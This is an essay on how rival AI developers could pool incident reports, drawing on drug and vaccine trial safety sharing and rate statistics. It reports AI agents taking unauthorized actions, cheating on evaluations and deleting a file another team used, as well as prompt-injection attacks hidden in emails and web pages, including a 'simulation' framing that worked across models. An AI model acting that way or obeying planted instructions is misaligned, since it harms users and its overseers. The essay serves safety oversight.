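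Vague warnings are a bigger problem. Developers commonly warn that a model may give wrong answers. If that warning made every wrong answer "expected", a developer could avoid reporting that its model recommended a fatal overdose. Under the drug rule, a vague or mild entry in the brochure does not make a more specific or severe event expected. On the same principle, "may give wrong medical advice" would not cover "recommends ten times the safe dose of a common painkiller to parents of small children".

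Pooling adds a complication that trials don't have, because each AI developer would have its own card. Investigators testing a drug for one sponsor all work from the same brochure, so an event that is unexpected for one is unexpected for all. But an agent that disables its own activity log might be a known problem at one company and unexpected at another. If the first company's card already lists the problem, the second may never get a report. A pool could avoid this with a shared list of known failures and the kinds of system each one affects. A developer would then report a failure if it was missing from the list, was worse than the entry described, or had appeared in a new kind of system.

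### How widely to draw the line

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which six large AI developers exchange some safety information, wants narrow definitions of reportable incidents. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that overly broad definitions could bring in so many reports that the ones worth acting on are hard to find, and that vague definitions would lead companies to report different things. The Forum would keep near misses and other early warnings out of mandatory reports to government and let companies share them voluntarily. Its members would be among the companies required to report, so they have an obvious interest in a short list. But the cancer office's experience supports their concern about volume, because FDA had fairly precise definitions and still received mostly uninformative reports.

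The opposing worry is that a narrow test discards the first signs of a new hazard, which are usually ambiguous. Merck's reviewers classify a case with too little information as "not related" to the drug. This filters out a lot of noise, but the first case of a new reaction may well arrive with missing records. European regulators prefer to receive every suspected case because of this fear, and Ball adds that they worry about missing a signal themselves as well as about sponsors missing one. More reports help guard against sponsors missing a signal but may make regulators more likely to miss one.

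Drug companies have eased this conflict by reporting at two speeds. Lilly sends investigators the individual reports that meet FDA's rule as they arise, and a list of the other cases every six months. FDA also receives safety information in annual reports, so an event that doesn't justify an urgent warning still reaches the regulator. An AI pool could likewise send an urgent report about the agent that copied the database, and put near misses, common errors and deaths with no sign of harmful behavior by the chatbot in a regular list, with counts for each model version. Six months would be too long to wait for that list, because a developer may have replaced the model by then.

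## What pooled data can show that one developer's cannot

Regular incident counts are more useful when several developers combine them, because one company may see too few cases of a rare harm to tell it from chance. Suppose five developers each offer an email assistant that might send a customer's private files to an attacker, and each logs 20 million sessions a month. Files also leak for reasons unrelated to AI, such as stolen passwords. If this happens once per 20 million sessions, each developer should expect about one leak a month even if its assistant is harmless, and the five together should expect about five.

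### What a month without leaks proves

A developer that sees no leaks can't conclude that its assistant never causes them. If the true rate is p per session, the chance of seeing no leaks in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so after n sessions with no leaks, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. For 20 million sessions, the bound is one leak per 6.7 million sessions, or three times the background rate.

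If none of the five developers sees a leak, the pooled bound is one per 33 million sessions, which is lower than the background rate. This should worry the developers more than it reassures them, because they would expect five leaks at the background rate, and the chance of seeing none would be less than 1%. They are probably missing leaks or have overestimated the background rate.

Drug trials are usually too small to reveal rare harms. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, gives the example of 6,000 patients who take a drug for six months with no cases of liver failure. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate of liver failure is one case per 1,000 patient-years. If the background rate is one per 100,000, the drug could multiply the risk many times without anyone noticing.

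### Ten leaks in 100 million sessions

When leaks do occur, the developers need to know how often chance alone would produce that many. If the events are independent and λ is the expected number, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of seeing k or more:

P(X ≥ k) = 1 − e^(−λ) × [1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

Suppose five developers each expect one leak a month (λ = 1) and each sees two. A harmless assistant would have two or more leaks in a month with probability 0.26, so no developer has reason to act on its own data. But the pooled total is ten leaks against an expected five, and the probability of ten or more is only 0.03.

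Pooling also makes a real problem easier to notice. Suppose a new attack doubles the leak rate everywhere, and companies investigate any monthly count that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. A single developer would investigate at four leaks, and would have a 14% chance of seeing that many. The pool would investigate at ten, and would have a 54% chance of reaching that total.

Now suppose that developer A sees six leaks and the other four see one each. The total is again ten, but the fault probably lies with A's assistant, because the chance of six or more leaks when one is expected is 0.0006. The chance that at least one of the five developers would see that many is still only 0.003. Someone who has only the total cannot tell this case from the one in which all five share a weakness.

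| Leaks at developers A to E | Total | Chance of a total this high | Chance of a count as high as A's at one developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 10 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 | 0.03 | 0.0006 |
| 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5 | 0.56 | 0.004 |

In the last row, pooling hides the problem because A has five leaks but the total is exactly as expected. *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool* (Serradell, Fretta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case with COVID-19 vaccines. Manufacturers compared cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, with the background rate and at first found nothing unusual. Then Israel's health ministry noticed cases among young men. When analysts split the figures by age and sex, the rate was clearly raised in younger people, particularly males, and after the second dose.

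A pool therefore needs each developer's count separately, under its name or a fixed code, along with its exposure. If A had handled 120 million sessions instead of 20 million, six leaks would match the background rate. The model version matters too. Suppose a developer has two leaks, both from a version that handled a quarter of its sessions. At the background rate, that version would have a 3% chance of two or more leaks, but a developer with four such versions would have about a 10% chance of seeing this in at least one of them.

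Developers that share their leak counts and usage figures can also check whether one assistant leaks unusually often without knowing the background rate, which is uncertain. If ten leaks fell at random among five equally used assistants, one assistant would have six or more only about 3% of the time, whatever the background rate was. No developer can make this comparison from its own data alone. The comparison works only if the companies have similar customers and look equally hard for leaks, since a company with better monitoring will find more leaks and its assistant will appear more dangerous.

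### False alarms

The figure of 0.03 for ten leaks is persuasive only if the pool tracks only leaks. A pool that tracks many kinds of incident will raise some false alarms by chance, as will a drug sponsor that tracks many kinds of event. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With two kinds of incident, the threshold becomes 2.5%, and the ten leaks no longer meet it. Developer A's six leaks are stronger evidence and would still meet the corrected threshold if the pool tested 16 kinds of incident at each of the five developers.

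Waiting for more data also helps. If the five developers have ten more leaks in the second month, the chance of a total that high falls to 0.003, but by then more customers have lost their files. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings* notes that most drug trials make no correction for safety findings, partly because researchers treat them as exploratory and many regulators prefer to be cautious. AI developers who pool their data could also skip the correction when deciding what to investigate, and use the stricter threshold when deciding whether a product is at fault.

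A loose threshold can create a lot of work, as vaccine makers found when European regulators told them to look for new harms by comparing reported cases with background rates. By late 2023, some companies were making more than 600 such comparisons. Some of the ratios were high, but Serradell and colleagues report that none led to a confirmed new harm. All the signals that the European regulator's safety committee identified in 2021 came from traditional methods, mainly reports of individual cases. Serradell and colleagues work for vaccine makers, which have an interest in doing fewer of these comparisons, but the researchers took the origin of the signals from the committee's minutes. Comparing counts was more useful for checking suspected harms than for finding new ones, so an AI pool should also include descriptions of individual cases.

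A larger pool does not correct a wrong background rate, and it can make false alarms more likely. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* tested this kind of comparison on events that vaccines do not cause and found that it gave false alarms 20% to 100% of the time in large databases. If the estimated background rate predicted 500 leaks across a pool, and the true rate were 10% higher, the comparison would have about a 70% chance of raising a false alarm.

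The Poisson formula also assumes that events are independent, and AI incidents often aren't. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of agents from Anthropic and OpenAI on a cybersecurity task. *Los agentes de OpenAI y Anthropic ya mintieron en una prueba* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the agents took 19 unauthorized actions in 122 runs, all of them in just ten runs. One attacker can also steal files from dozens of customers in a day. Analysts should count such a group of events once, so that a cluster doesn't look like a rising rate.

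### How alike rival models are

Adding up five developers' leaks makes most sense if their assistants fail in similar ways. Drugs in the same class at least share a mechanism. AI models from different companies often have similar architectures, overlapping training data, the same uses and the same attackers. But their safety training and safeguards differ, and a developer may replace a model within weeks.

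Statisticians who combine drug trials must decide whether the drug has the same true effect in every trial. A fixed-effect model assumes that it does. A random-effects model lets the true effect vary between trials, and so gives a wider margin of error. For AI, the better assumption depends on the kind of failure.

Attacks often carry over from one model to another. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety. The 464 participants tried to control agents by hiding instructions in emails, web pages and other material that the agents read. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

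The researchers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. These rates are high, given that an attack did not always work again even on the model it had originally beaten. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, a Chinese model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One group of nearly identical attacks, based on telling the agent that it was inside a simulation, succeeded on nine models.

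These models date from 2025, and the results may exaggerate how well attacks transfer because participants could reuse on one model what had worked on another. But *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found the same pattern with different attacks. Attacks that succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, while many that succeeded against weaker models failed on the strongest one. A warning from the developer with the best defenses is therefore valuable to everyone, but that developer may learn little from its rivals' failures.

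Models also tend to make the same mistakes when no one is attacking them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of three rival models were strongly correlated (0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions) and suggested shared training data as one cause. Neither study measured harm to users, but the results suggest that if one developer's chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, competing developers should ask their own models the same question.

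Cheating by agents varies much more. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested sometimes tried to break the rules of a cybersecurity task, but the methods varied widely, and more capable models did not consistently cheat more or less. AISI concluded that training details substantially shape this behavior.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, shows how much cheating rates differ between developers' models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates.

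However, models from the same developer can cheat at different rates. Two of Google's newer models, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon, are dated six days apart in the tracker, and they cheated in 18.6% and 8.0% of runs. Averaging GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give about 24%, which is 30 times the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra and less than half the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash. For cheating, the pool should report a separate rate for each version.

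The strength of safeguards can vary widely between models. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that, for some kinds of harmful request, getting past one model's safeguards took 40 times as much expert effort as getting past the other's. AISI still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

A fix may also transfer between models less well than the failure it addresses. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a cybersecurity test, and all but one cheated. Telling the models not to cheat, and warning that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the overall rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But anti-cheating instructions made four of the models cheat more often. A developer should therefore test a rival's fix on its own models before relying on it.

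### Measuring use without revealing it

Even in a controlled test, counts can mislead if we don't know how many runs each model had. TIC's en la Web reports that in AISI's August test, Anthropic's model took 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions and OpenAI's took two. Anthropic's model had a far higher rate if each model had half of the 122 runs, but the rates were almost the same if Anthropic's had 109 runs and OpenAI's had 13.

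AI developers should find exposure easier to measure than vaccine makers did. In *Global Safety Assessment of Adverse Events of Special Interest*, a study of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, researchers had to assume that people had received 58% of the doses distributed. An AI developer's servers can record every session except those that customers run on downloaded copies of a model.

Choosing what to count is harder. A session might be a single question or an agent's six hours of work, so hours or actions may be a better measure for agents. For rates of leaked files, the pooled count should include only sessions in which the assistant could both read private files and send messages.

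Developers have good reasons to keep these numbers secret. Monthly session counts for each product and version would show rivals which products are growing, whether a launch succeeded and how much computing power the company may need. Exchanging them could also raise antitrust problems. Publishing a rate instead doesn't hide the session count from rivals who know the number of leaks. If developer A had six leaks at a rate of 0.3 per million sessions, they can work out that it had 20 million sessions.

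A trusted third party, such as a government agency or an auditor, could receive the counts and the exposure, do the calculations, and tell the developers only what they need to know. It could privately warn A that its leak rate is unusually high, or warn all five developers that they seem to share a weakness. Gray Swan's competition divided its data similarly. Each participating AI company received the attacks on its own models and on models anyone can download, while the British and American government AI testing institutes received everything.

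The US and European disease control agencies counted vaccine doses and published the totals by manufacturer until 2023. Serradell and colleagues write that after the agencies stopped, regulators kept asking for comparisons, and companies had to use less accurate estimates or leave out newer cases. An AI pool would need a third party committed to collecting usage figures for as long as the pool runs.

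Developers can use cryptography to calculate a total without revealing their individual figures. Each of the five developers splits its number of sessions into five random-looking pieces that add up to the true number. It keeps one piece and sends one to each rival. Each company then adds up the five pieces it holds and announces the result. The five results add up to 100 million sessions, but no company has seen another's figure. The developers can repeat the process for leaks and find that there were ten in total.

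That gives the pooled rate, but it can't show whether A is responsible for six of the ten leaks. More complex methods can compare each developer's leaks with its own sessions and reveal only whether the rate crosses an agreed threshold. Even then, some secrets are hard to protect in such a small group. If the pool announces total sessions, any four members who share their figures can subtract them from the total and learn the fifth's. When a sixth company joins, the increase in the total roughly shows its size.

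Neither a third party nor a cryptographic system ensures that the original figures are right, but a third party can ask a developer how it counted its sessions and check a sample of its logs. For a pool of only five or six companies, those checks are probably more useful than the extra secrecy of a cryptographic system.

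## How rival drug companies have shared safety findings during trials

Competing drug companies have relied on outsiders to compare their safety data. Findings from one company's trial have reached its rivals by four routes while studies were still running, and each gave the rivals something different.

| Route | Who saw the identified results | What rival companies received | AI counterpart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
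| The regulator compares products | The regulator | A conclusion, or an order to stop | A government body that receives every developer's incident reports |
| One monitoring committee oversees several companies' trials | The committee and the trials' statisticians | Advice about their own trial | One outside panel that reviews incidents at all developers |
| Rivals agree to compare cases | The companies and invited experts | Clinical and laboratory data on individual patients | Developers with the same failure compare their logs |
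| Monitoring committees talk to one another | Committee members and the statisticians who combine the data | Nothing directly | Each developer's outside reviewers compare notes |

### A death in Rennes

In January 2016 a research firm in Rennes, France, was testing BIA 10-2474 on healthy volunteers for the Portuguese company Bial. The drug blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down one of the brain's chemical messengers. Ninety volunteers received it at various doses. According to RAPS (2016), one volunteer went to hospital on January 10, the fifth day of dosing at 50 mg. In all, one volunteer died and five others needed hospital care, four of them for neurological injuries.

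Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, had its own FAAH blocker in two trials for depression and social anxiety. It voluntarily suspended dosing after reports from France on January 15, five days after the first volunteer fell ill. A spokesperson told BioCentury that about 120 patients had taken Janssen's drug with no reported serious events (*Janssen halts trials of FAAH inhibitor*, 2016).

Janssen couldn't tell from the French reports whether its own drug carried the same danger. The FDA had a better chance of finding out because it could examine confidential safety data on several FAAH blockers. It announced a review on January 22, and Janssen's and Pfizer's drugs remained on hold during the review, as Scrip's *French Trial Tragedy* records. In August, after exchanging information with the European and French agencies, the FDA concluded that the toxicity was unique to Bial's drug (CenterWatch,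 *FDA finds U.S. drugs related to French BIA 10-2474 do not pose*). The public statement, issued nearly seven months after the review began, gave rivals the conclusion without the data behind it.

The French medicines agency, ANSM, had meanwhile convened a committee of independent experts, who suggested why the other drugs might be safer. Their *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016) compared how selectively each drug hits its target, FAAH. Bial's drug began to block other enzymes at 50 to 100 times the concentration that blocked FAAH, while for Pfizer's drug the ratio was about 14,000. Bial had tested its drug against only eight other enzymes, whereas Pfizer had tested against 68 targets and Janssen against 50. The volunteers who fell ill were taking roughly ten times the dose that seemed to block FAAH completely, so the excess probably attached to something else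 in the brain, though the experts couldn't say exactly what.

The committee knew of no similar toxicity with other FAAH blockers, so pooling reports of side effects would not have warned Bial and would have made its drug look safer than it was. Details of how rival companies had designed and tested their drugs might have helped more. The committee asked for a European and international debate on access to data from ongoing and earlier first-in-human trials, despite the commercial interests involved.

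The same could happen with the email assistants. If four developers have never seen their assistants leak a file, the fifth learns little about its own. But the fifth should worry if it tested against eight kinds of attack and the others tested against 68.

### Excess deaths in two myeloma trials

In 2017 the danger looked more likely to extend to rival companies' drugs. Merck was testing pembrolizumab, a cancer drug that removes a brake on the immune system, in people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. In two trials, patients took a standard two-drug combination with or without pembrolizumab. FDA (2017) reported the deaths that had occurred up to June 2.

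| Trial | Patients | Deaths with pembrolizumab | Deaths without | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KEYNOTE-183 | 249 | 29 | 21 | 1.61 (0.91 to 2.85) |
| KEYNOTE-185 | 301 | 19 | 9 | 2.06 (0.93 to 4.55) |

A hazard ratio of 1.61 means patients on pembrolizumab died at 1.61 times the rate of the others. Both intervals include 1, which would mean no difference, so neither trial is conclusive alone. Combining them with a fixed-effect model gives a hazard ratio of about 1.75, with an interval of roughly 1.10 to 2.78, which excludes 1. The model assumes one true effect, which may not hold because the trials used different partner drugs and enrolled patients at different stages of the disease. Still, the combined evidence is stronger than either trial's.

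Merck stopped enrolling patients on June 12 on the advice of its outside monitoring committee. The FDA had also asked for an interim analysis of KEYNOTE-185, according to *The Role of Monoclonal Antibodies in the First-Line Treatment of Transplant-Ineligible Patients*. On July 3 the FDA required Merck to take all patients in both trials off the drug, and on August 31 the agency published the figures.

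FDA then turned to companies testing similar drugs. On September 6 Bristol-Myers Squibb announced partial holds, which stop part of a trial, on three myeloma studies of its drug nivolumab. According to its press release (Pipeline Review, 2017), FDA based the decision on studies of other companies' drugs. A day later AstraZeneca (2017) reported five partial holds and one full hold on trials that its partner Celgene was running. Celgene (2017) had seen no change in the balance of risks and benefits in those trials. In total FDA halted about 30 trials of such combinations, according to NHS's *Elotuzumab plus Pomalidomide and Dexamethasone for Multiple Myeloma*.

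The rivals received an order, and the death counts were public. By then, twelve weeks had passed since Merck stopped enrolling patients, and nine since FDA took Merck's patients off the drug. FDA may have spoken to the companies privately before they made their announcements, so the delay could be shorter. During the delay, the rivals' patients could have been taking a dangerous drug combination.

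FDA could act because it already knew from sponsors' applications which companies were combining similar drugs in similar patients. After a leak at one AI developer, a government body for AI would likewise need to know which other companies' assistants can read private files and send messages without approval. Incident reports alone wouldn't reveal that, because a company that hadn't yet had an incident wouldn't have sent any.

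An agency overseeing AI developers would also need to weigh the harm from false alarms. FDA's holds in 2017 were often temporary, and in 2018 it let the last of the three nivolumab trials resume after changes to the protocol (Bristol-Myers Squibb, 2018). But the FAAH trials were delayed for months over a danger their drugs didn't share, and switching off an email assistant could disrupt millions of customers. FDA had no test for Janssen's drug that would give an answer within days, but an AI agency could ask the other developers to run the attack on their own assistants and report back in that time, then order a shutdown only where the attack works.

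### One committee for four vaccine makers

A shared monitoring committee can review safety data from several companies' trials without waiting for a regulator to collect it. In June 2020 the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases appointed one committee for all federally funded Covid-19 vaccine trials. *Data and Safety Monitoring of COVID-19 Vaccine Clinical Trials*, written by Joffe, Babiker and other committee members and staff, describes its work. The committee had 11 members, none with financial ties to a company developing a Covid-19 vaccine, and oversaw trials by Moderna, Janssen, AstraZeneca and Novavax with more than 100,000 participants in total.

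A meeting usually covered one trial and had the standard open and closed sessions. In the closed session, the committee saw the results by group, presented by statisticians who were under contract to the company but otherwise independent of it. The company and the government agencies returned at the end to hear the recommendation. If a participant had a serious event that needed individual attention, the committee also learned whether that person had received the vaccine.

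Under this arrangement, no company saw a rival's data, and companies ordinarily didn't see their own results by group. The committee could make an exception if the evidence was compelling. After its first look at Moderna's results, it recommended telling the company that the vaccine was working.

When reports of blood clots after AstraZeneca's vaccine emerged in Europe, the committee reviewed similar events in all its trials to see whether Covid-19 vaccines in general might be causing them. None of the four companies could have done that alone, because none had the others' data.

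Another of the committee's cases shows that shared trial data can miss rare harms. A volunteer who had received Janssen's vaccine developed a clot in a vein that drains the brain, together with a low platelet count. The trial paused, and the committee supported restarting it. No other participant had a similar reaction. But more cases appeared once the public began receiving the vaccine, and US authorities recommended pausing its use. The pause lasted ten days. Even if 50,000 vaccinated volunteers had had no such clots, a rate of about one in 17,000 would still have been plausible under the rule of three. AI developers have an advantage in detecting rare harms, since their products may handle millions of sessions in a month.

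The committee also tried to make the trials more alike. Some companies planned one or two early looks at whether the vaccine worked, while others wanted to check continuously. The committee recommended the first approach for all of them and pushed for more consistent definitions of a Covid-19 case. An AI panel would have to do similar work before it could compare leak rates.

Government money made the arrangement possible. The vaccine program had almost $10 billion, and the companies running the trials signed research agreements with the government. Pfizer and BioNTech ran their trial without that funding and had a separate committee, so the comparison left out one of the leading vaccines. Even within the program, the committee's chair could discuss safety with the FDA only if the company agreed, and the committee had to amend its charter to allow such discussions.

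A government could similarly require AI developers to take part in a shared panel as a condition of its contracts. This requirement would not apply to developers that didn't seek those contracts.

### Four gene therapy makers compare cases

Rivals can also give each other data directly. The clearest example comes from trials of gene therapies for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that destroys the muscles of boys who can't make a working form of the protein dystrophin. Three companies (Pfizer, Sarepta and Solid Biosciences) and a French nonprofit, Genethon, were each testing a therapy that used a virus to carry a shortened dystrophin gene into the boys' muscles.

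In a message to families, Pfizer reported three serious cases of muscle weakness among boys who had received its gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy (DMD). Two of the cases involved inflammation of the heart. Its monitoring committee had concluded that certain mutations in the dystrophin gene might increase the risk, and the company proposed to exclude boys who had them. The other three developers had seen the same kind of reaction by then or soon afterward. CGTLive's *At Risk Genotypes for DMD Gene Therapy Identified* reports that it had occurred in all four programs and that the FDA had at some point halted all of them except Genethon's, which was running in France.

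In March 2022 two academic doctors, Francesco Muntoni in London and Carsten Bönnemann at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), brought the four sponsors together, according to Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *NIH Working Group to Better Understand Immune Response in Gene Therapy Trials*. They shared clinical and laboratory data and convened a panel of experts, according to Fierce Biotech's *Pfizer, Sarepta team with fellow DMD gene therapy makers*. The sponsors disclosed their first findings that month.

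The full account took longer. In *Dystrophin immunity after gene therapy for Duchenne's muscular dystrophy*, a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Bönnemann, Belluscio and colleagues (2023) described five boys who had received three different products. Laboratory results suggested that the boys' T cells, a type of immune cell, were attacking the new protein. *From molecular correction to functional rescue*, a later review, explains that the viruses and genetic switches differed between trials, but the affected boys were all missing part of the dystrophin gene. Because their bodies had never made the corresponding part of the protein, their immune systems could treat it as foreign when the therapy supplied it.

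Bönnemann said in CGTLive's *Carsten Bönnemann, MD, on Identifying At-Risk Genotypes for DMD Gene Therapy* that the group could compare the cases and genes quickly "only by coming together with all the sponsors". That may give Pfizer's committee too little credit, since it had already suspected the mutations from its own three cases. But Pfizer couldn't tell from those cases whether the danger came from its own product or from something the therapies shared. The pooled cases pointed to a shared cause, which the researchers called a "class effect". BioPharma Dive reported that the companies then began excluding new patients with the suspect mutations, although some boys who had them hadn't become weak.

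Later cases helped narrow down the cause. *Adeno-Associated Virus Toxicity in Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy*, a 2026 review, counts six cases. Five patients had large deletions and the sixth had a smaller mutation, but all six lacked the same short region of the protein.

Several things made this exchange easier than most. All four sponsors had the problem, so none could use it to make a rival look uniquely dangerous. The FDA had halted most of their programs, so each needed an answer. They were also comparing individual reactions, which revealed little about whose therapy worked best. Company staff and academics had already discussed such reactions openly at a January meeting, which *2022 Muscular Dystrophy Association Summit* (2023) describes.

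If email assistants from three AI developers leaked five customers' files within a month, each developer would have one or two cases and a long list of possible causes. An outside researcher who compared the five logs might find that every attack arrived in a calendar invitation. The developers could then block that route, and a fourth company could do so before it had an incident. The researcher would have to see private messages to find the pattern, but the developers would only need to know about the invitations.

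This kind of meeting works best for a failure that several companies already know they have. Bial would have had much less reason to call one in 2016, because its competitors' drugs weren't hurting anyone. An AI developer that was the only one with an embarrassing failure would also have much less reason to call a meeting, even though its warning might be the most useful to others.

### When monitoring committees talk to one another

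Two companies can also keep their separate committees and let them exchange results. Statisticians have long debated this practice. Dixon and Lagakos asked in 2000 whether committees should share confidential interim data.

Sharing safety findings is useful because early results from a single trial can mislead. Suppose the committee monitoring a trial sees eight deaths on the drug and three on placebo. It might reasonably wait for more data if a larger trial of a similar drug has found no difference, but waiting is harder to defend if the larger trial has also found more deaths on the drug. Without sharing, each committee has to decide without the other trial's results.

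One argument against sharing is that separate trials are valuable partly because each can reveal errors in the other. If the second committee stops its trial because of the first trial's early results, and those results were due to chance, the second trial can no longer reveal the mistake. Sharing also gives more people access to unblinded data, which makes leaks more likely.

During the pandemic, a group at Vanderbilt University tried to get the benefits without these drawbacks. *Securely sharing DSMB reports to speed decision making* (Dilts, Harrell and colleagues, 2022) describes how the group recruited four trials of convalescent plasma, the antibody-rich part of blood from people who have recovered from Covid-19. Statisticians at Vanderbilt would convert each trial's data to a common format and prepare a joint report. The trials' own staff would not see the combined results. Voting committee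 members could read the report only in closed session and couldn't download it.

The legal work took too long for most of this to happen. One of the four, an international trial called CONCOR-1, joined late. Its team needed nine weeks to agree to take part and supply its documents and some mock data, then another 11 weeks to complete the contract for the real data. During those 11 weeks, its own committee recommended that it stop enrolling because the plasma was unlikely to prove effective. The contract for two trials led from Johns Hopkins University was also delayed, and the group never combined their data. In the end, only the committee for Vanderbilt's own trial read a report with another trial's results in time to use them.

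The committee members who gave feedback found the extra safety data most helpful and the data on patients' outcomes least helpful. They also warned that comparing trials could mislead if one had actively looked for a side effect and another had only recorded what patients mentioned.

The World Health Organization set up a simpler exchange. The protocol for *Post-exposure prophylaxis against SARS-CoV-2 in close contacts of confirmed COVID-19 cases (CORIPREV)* states that the trial's committee will confidentially send its closed report after each meeting to committees overseeing closely related trials, and that those committees will do the same. This avoids the work of combining data, but each committee has to interpret reports that may define and count events differently.

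Neither arrangement is a direct precedent for commercial rivals. Universities and hospitals ran the plasma trials, and although they may compete for patients and prestige, they weren't trying to outsell one another. A company would have more to lose if its interim results leaked.

The equivalent for AI developers would be outside reviewers who can each see one company's incidents, model versions and safeguards, and who are allowed to discuss them with other companies' reviewers. A reviewer who found two unexplained leaks at developer A could ask whether developer B's reviewer had seen any, without either developer learning the other's figures. The reviewers would need clear rules on what they could tell the company they review, because suddenly telling it to check calendar invitations, for example, would suggest that a rival had just been attacked through one.

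### Rare rescues or a routine

One objection to these precedents is that they were all emergencies. A death prompted the FAAH review, and the vaccine committee and plasma project began during a pandemic. The gene therapy makers cooperated after boys in their trials became seriously ill. Thousands of other trials ran in those years, and most of their sponsors probably never received a competitor's confidential safety findings.

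The objection applies least to the regulator, which can compare rival sponsors' reports whenever it sees a reason to. In 2016 and 2017, an unusual amount of the FDA's work became public.

Shared committees are also less unusual than the vaccine example suggests. In a 2021 talk at the Duke Clinical Research Institute, Susan Ellenberg, a member of the vaccine committee, said that using a single committee for several trials was "fairly common now" in research networks for cancer and AIDS. But such a network usually coordinates its own trials, whereas the vaccine committee oversaw products that would compete for the same customers. Joffe and colleagues thought this use of a shared committee set a precedent.

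The objection applies most strongly to direct exchange between companies. The Duchenne group formed to explain one reaction, so its success doesn't show that rivals would routinely send each other every serious case. NIH once ran pooled reporting for gene-transfer trials, but that system failed.

The successful cases may also give too favorable a picture, because a finding that never reaches a rival usually leaves no public record. There is no proof in any of these cases that a patient was harmed because another company withheld a warning. The closest is the gap of up to 12 weeks in 2017, when myeloma patients in rivals' trials could still take combinations like the one in Merck's. Celgene saw no sign of harm in its own trials, but Merck saw a difference only after dozens of deaths, and a smaller trial could easily have missed a similar difference. So we can't tell whether anyone died because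 of the delay.

Dilts and colleagues needed at least three weeks to prepare and check a combined report, but CONCOR-1's data contract alone took 11 weeks. The vaccine committee could check for clots across its trials when the concern arose because the companies had accepted the committee and its rules in advance. If AI developers started drafting a contract after the first leak and took as long as CONCOR-1, they might finish 20 weeks later, when the model version that leaked the files was no longer in use.

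## What AI developers share with each other now

Six large AI developers already have a contract for sharing some kinds of safety information. All the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed it in March 2025. In May 2026 the members were Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, describes sharing as voluntary and open only to members. The Forum had spent about a year with its members' experts and lawyers deciding what to cover and which legal protections they needed. That is more than twice as long as the plasma trial CONCOR-1 took to join its pool.

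That year, Anthropic published several jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards, and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models. In both cases, the Forum helped notify researchers doing the same work at other member companies.

### What the Forum's members may send

The agreement covers three categories of information.

| Category | What it covers | Closest example from earlier sections |
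| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended function, such as jailbreaks or corrupted training data | The hidden instruction that makes an email assistant send out private files |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it, including who is behind them | The attacker who planted the instruction |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously | Perhaps the agent that copied a customer database, if it showed a new ability |

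The Forum defined the categories narrowly, around risks to national security and public safety. They do not obviously cover a chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of a common medicine, or the death of a user in distress.

The categories also describe hazards, whereas a sponsor's drug safety report describes an event, such as a patient's liver failure. A Forum member can report that a jailbreak works, perhaps one found in its own laboratory, without saying whether anyone has used it or how many customers it harmed. The Forum has not said whether members send each other reports of deployment incidents.

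Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for the nine purposes listed in the Forum's May 2026 issue brief. These include testing models, improving safeguards, detecting threats, fixing the recipient's own weaknesses and preparing for incidents. For example, a company that receives a rival's jailbreak can try it on its own model, then generate training examples that teach the model to resist it. The nine purposes don't include warning the rival's customers to win their business.

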